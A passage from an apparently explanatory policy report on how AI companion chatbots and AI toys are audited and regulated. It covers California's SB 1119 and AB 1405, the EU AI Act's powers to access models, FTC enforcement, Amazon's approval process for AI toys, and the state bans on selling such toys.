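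An audit of a fast-changing chatbot will usually be out of date long before two years have passed. The extra audits would help only when the operator itself concludes that a change has made the chatbot riskier.

The auditor can see "all documentation reasonably necessary" for the audit. The company can require the auditor to read it on the premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying. An auditor could reasonably argue that logs and configuration records count as documentation. But the law gives no explicit right to run the model, examine its weights or record what the servers send, so an audit under it could be closer to AAL-1, the lowest assurance level, than to the higher levels.

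The auditor's findings reach the public in stages:

1. The auditor gives the full report to the company, which must keep it for as long as the chatbot is in use, plus five years.
2. Within 30 business days, the company sends the attorney general a summary. A company officer attests that the summary is accurate, but not under penalty of perjury.
3. Within 90 days of receiving the report, the company posts a shorter summary on its website.
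4. The attorney general can obtain the full report "for cause". The company can make reasonable redactions to protect trade secrets and privacy, and the report stays confidential.

The lead auditor probably won't have to certify the results under penalty of perjury either. SB 1119 contains two versions of the audit rules, and the one with that requirement applies only if AB 1405, a separate bill on AI auditors, doesn't become law and take effect by January 2027. Newsom signed AB 1405 too, so the other version should apply.

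By 2028 the attorney general must set up a public system for complaints about companion chatbots. A parent could use it to submit a transcript in which a toy explains where to find matches, and such a complaint could give the attorney general cause to ask for a full report.

The June 2026 draft, as described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), would have produced much more evidence than the enacted law. The table compares the two.

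| | June draft | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of audits | Every year | Every two years, and before some riskier changes |
| What the attorney general receives | The full report | A summary, or the full report for cause |
| Access for researchers | Anonymised, combined audit data | None |
| Data from actual use in the risk assessment | Required | Not specifically required |

Industry groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce had called the draft too prescriptive and burdensome. The American Innovators Network argued that it would impose disproportionate costs on startups. The enacted law exempts operators with gross revenue below $500 million from audits until 2032, which largely addresses the concern about startups. The exemption probably also covers most makers of AI toys, although the law's other duties still apply to them.

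For those companies, the penalties may matter more than the audits. The law forbids operators to sell personal information that a chatbot gathers from children. If a secret sale were worth $200,000 and had a 5% chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed $4 million to deter it. At $15,000 per child, the maximum penalty would exceed that amount if the sale affected at least 267 children. A court could award less, and a small company might be unable to pay.

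### Who may audit, and to what standard

From 1 January 2029, the auditor law, which CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces, requires anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with California law to register with the state first. Registration does little to test competence. Applicants list any certifications they hold, describe their services in up to 500 words, and submit their standard procedure with references to the standards they apply. The state must make clear that it doesn't endorse the auditors on its list.

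The rules on independence are stricter. An auditor can't have a financial or business interest likely to impair its judgement, audit its own work, or use staff who, within the past 12 months, had major responsibility at the company for the subject being audited. The audited company can still pay the auditor. Individual auditors may not seek a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version of the bill would have banned them from accepting one for 12 months afterwards.

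The first child-safety audits are due by the day auditor registration becomes compulsory, so a company could finish its first audit in 2028 with an unregistered auditor. Adam's Law would still require that auditor to be an independent third party, but the detailed rules apply only to registered auditors.

Adam's Law requires auditors to follow "widely recognized industry standards" where suitable ones exist. This could leave auditors to rely heavily on their own judgment when they assess how a chatbot talks to a six-year-old. The law gives them no right to see weights or data flows, but they must report any important gaps in their access. For example, an auditor who couldn't record a server's traffic would have to disclose this in the full report if it mattered to the audit. The law doesn't list these gaps among the subjects that the company's summary for the attorney general must cover.

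The third law, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, has the state designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The state must publish its criteria by 1 January 2028, after consulting groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. No company has to hire one of these organisations. The main incentive to do so is that an audit following a standard identified under the law would be relevant, though not conclusive, evidence in a lawsuit over harm.

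### The European Commission's access to models

The European Union's AI Act goes further on access by letting the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind most chatbots. The Commission can do this if a company's documents don't show whether it complies with the Act, or to investigate EU-wide risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

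To evaluate a model, the Commission can ask for access through an API or by other technical means, including source code. The Act doesn't mention weights here, but "other technical means" could plausibly include running tests on the model's internals. A company that refuses access, or gives false information in reply to a formal request, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

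Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained these enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, so by early December it had held them for only four months. These powers are better suited to checking identity claims than anything in the California laws. The Commission could, for example, ask for the model described in a safety report and compare its answers with those of the public service.

The same powers would help little in checking a toymaker's promise to delete recordings, because they concern the model and its developer. European data-protection authorities have separate powers to obtain personal data, enter a company's premises and inspect its equipment, so they could look for the recordings directly.

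### The FTC and deceptive claims

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can take action against companies that mislead consumers. A company needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim in its advertising when it makes the claim. If a toymaker prints "runs offline" on a box, the FTC can therefore ask what evidence the company had at the time. The agency may not have to prove that the toy sends data, because making the claim without adequate evidence can itself be deceptive.

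The FTC can also demand documents and testimony about what happens on a company's servers. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle allegations by the FTC and the Justice Department that it had kept children's Alexa voice recordings indefinitely and failed to delete all the data parents asked it to delete. Recording the traffic from a smart speaker couldn't have revealed what Amazon kept on its servers.

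A penalty has little effect if the company can't pay it. In 2025 the robot-toy maker Apitor settled allegations that third-party software in its app had collected children's locations without parental consent. The settlement included a $500,000 penalty but suspended it because Apitor couldn't afford it.

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how the companies test for harm to children, enforce age limits and use what people tell the chatbots. Such an inquiry doesn't accuse a company of breaking the law, and it can take years. The FTC began a similar one into social media and video services in December 2020 and published its staff report in September 2024.

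### What customers and retailers demand

A large customer can reject a closed model because it distrusts the company behind it. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute that began when the company sought assurances that the government wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The security argument concerns what Anthropic could do, so it doesn't require technical evidence that the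 company ever altered a deployed model. Attestation could show that the Pentagon's copy still had the digest the Pentagon had approved, but not what Anthropic had trained the model to do beforehand.

Retailers can act much faster than courts. Amazon began removing AI toys from its store about two weeks after PIRG published its 2026 tests, according to *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* (Tangermann, 2026). The eufy settlement came more than two years after the first disclosure. A retailer also needs less evidence than a court. Amazon removed Miko's toys along with those of brands that had done much worse in PIRG's tests, so removal doesn't show that a toy failed a test.

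Brands now need Amazon's approval to sell AI toys in its store. *Amazon removes AI toys from unapproved brands after safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) lists four conditions. The right-hand column shows how an outside laboratory could check each one.

| Amazon's condition | A possible check |
|---|---|
| The experience is suitable for children | Hold long test conversations with secret questions |
| The toy complies with privacy laws | Record its traffic and inspect the company's storage settings |
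| Parents consent where the law requires it | See whether the toy sends anything before a parent consents |
| Parents can control their child's activity and data | Switch on each control and try to get around it |

Amazon may ask for evidence of this kind, but its public statements don't describe any. A parent can't tell whether an approved toy has passed an independent test or its maker only signed a form. Rachel Franz of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group that helped lead the campaign against the toys, told Giella that it "remains unclear" how Amazon will approve toys. Franz said that a few AI toys had "slipped through the cracks", and she wants Amazon to make the process transparent and involve child development experts.

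Ulanoff (2026), in *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store*, compares the new screening to the kind Amazon might use for fire extinguishers and life jackets. The comparison would be reassuring if Amazon named the standard an AI toy has to meet, as it does for ordinary toys in Europe. According to the staff account Ammy_Amazon on Amazon's seller forum, sellers of children's toys in the EU and UK have needed verification from an independent testing company since September 2025, instead of uploading their own documents. Ecommerce Germany's *New Amazon policy forces sellers of toys to their knees* reports that the annual check uses the toy-safety standards EN 71 and EN 62115. These cover hazards such as small parts and overheating, so an AI teddy bear could meet both and still tell a child where to find knives. Amazon could add checks of conversations and data flows to its existing system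 for outside testing.

Walmart told Giella that it blocks AI-powered or internet-connected children's toys that don't meet its certification requirements. eBay, which received the same open letter from campaigners as Amazon, had not removed its AI toys by early December.

Byline Times reported in November 2026 that at least 28 AI toys were on sale in Britain with no evidence of safety testing. Toys could therefore reach British customers without their makers publishing any such evidence. The report doesn't show that the toys were unsafe, because some makers may have tested them without publishing the results. According to Constantin, a separate BBC investigation found that a teddy sold for three-year-olds had brought up self-harm unprompted.

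### Pauses on sales

California and New York are banning some AI toys without waiting for better evidence. California will ban the manufacture and sale of certain AI companion toys designed for children under 16 for four years from 1 January 2027. New York's five-year ban starts on 22 February 2027 and covers certain toys for children aged 12 and under. Amazon has said it won't sell the toys in California once the ban takes effect, according to KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns* (2026).

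A ban on sales is easier to enforce than a rule about supervision, because an inspector can buy a toy but can't watch every child who plays with one. The difficulty is deciding which toys the ban covers. If only the stated age counted, the toys that sellers listed on Amazon for ages 16 to 18 but promoted for three-year-olds would escape both bans. An inspector would also need to look at the advertising, the packaging and the toy itself to judge what age the maker designed it for.

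The bans don't remove toys that families already own. If those toys count as companion chatbots, Adam's Law will still require their makers to limit children's use and protect children's data. But if California's ban ends on schedule at the start of 2031, toymakers with less than $500 million in revenue could return to the market a year before the law requires them to have an audit.
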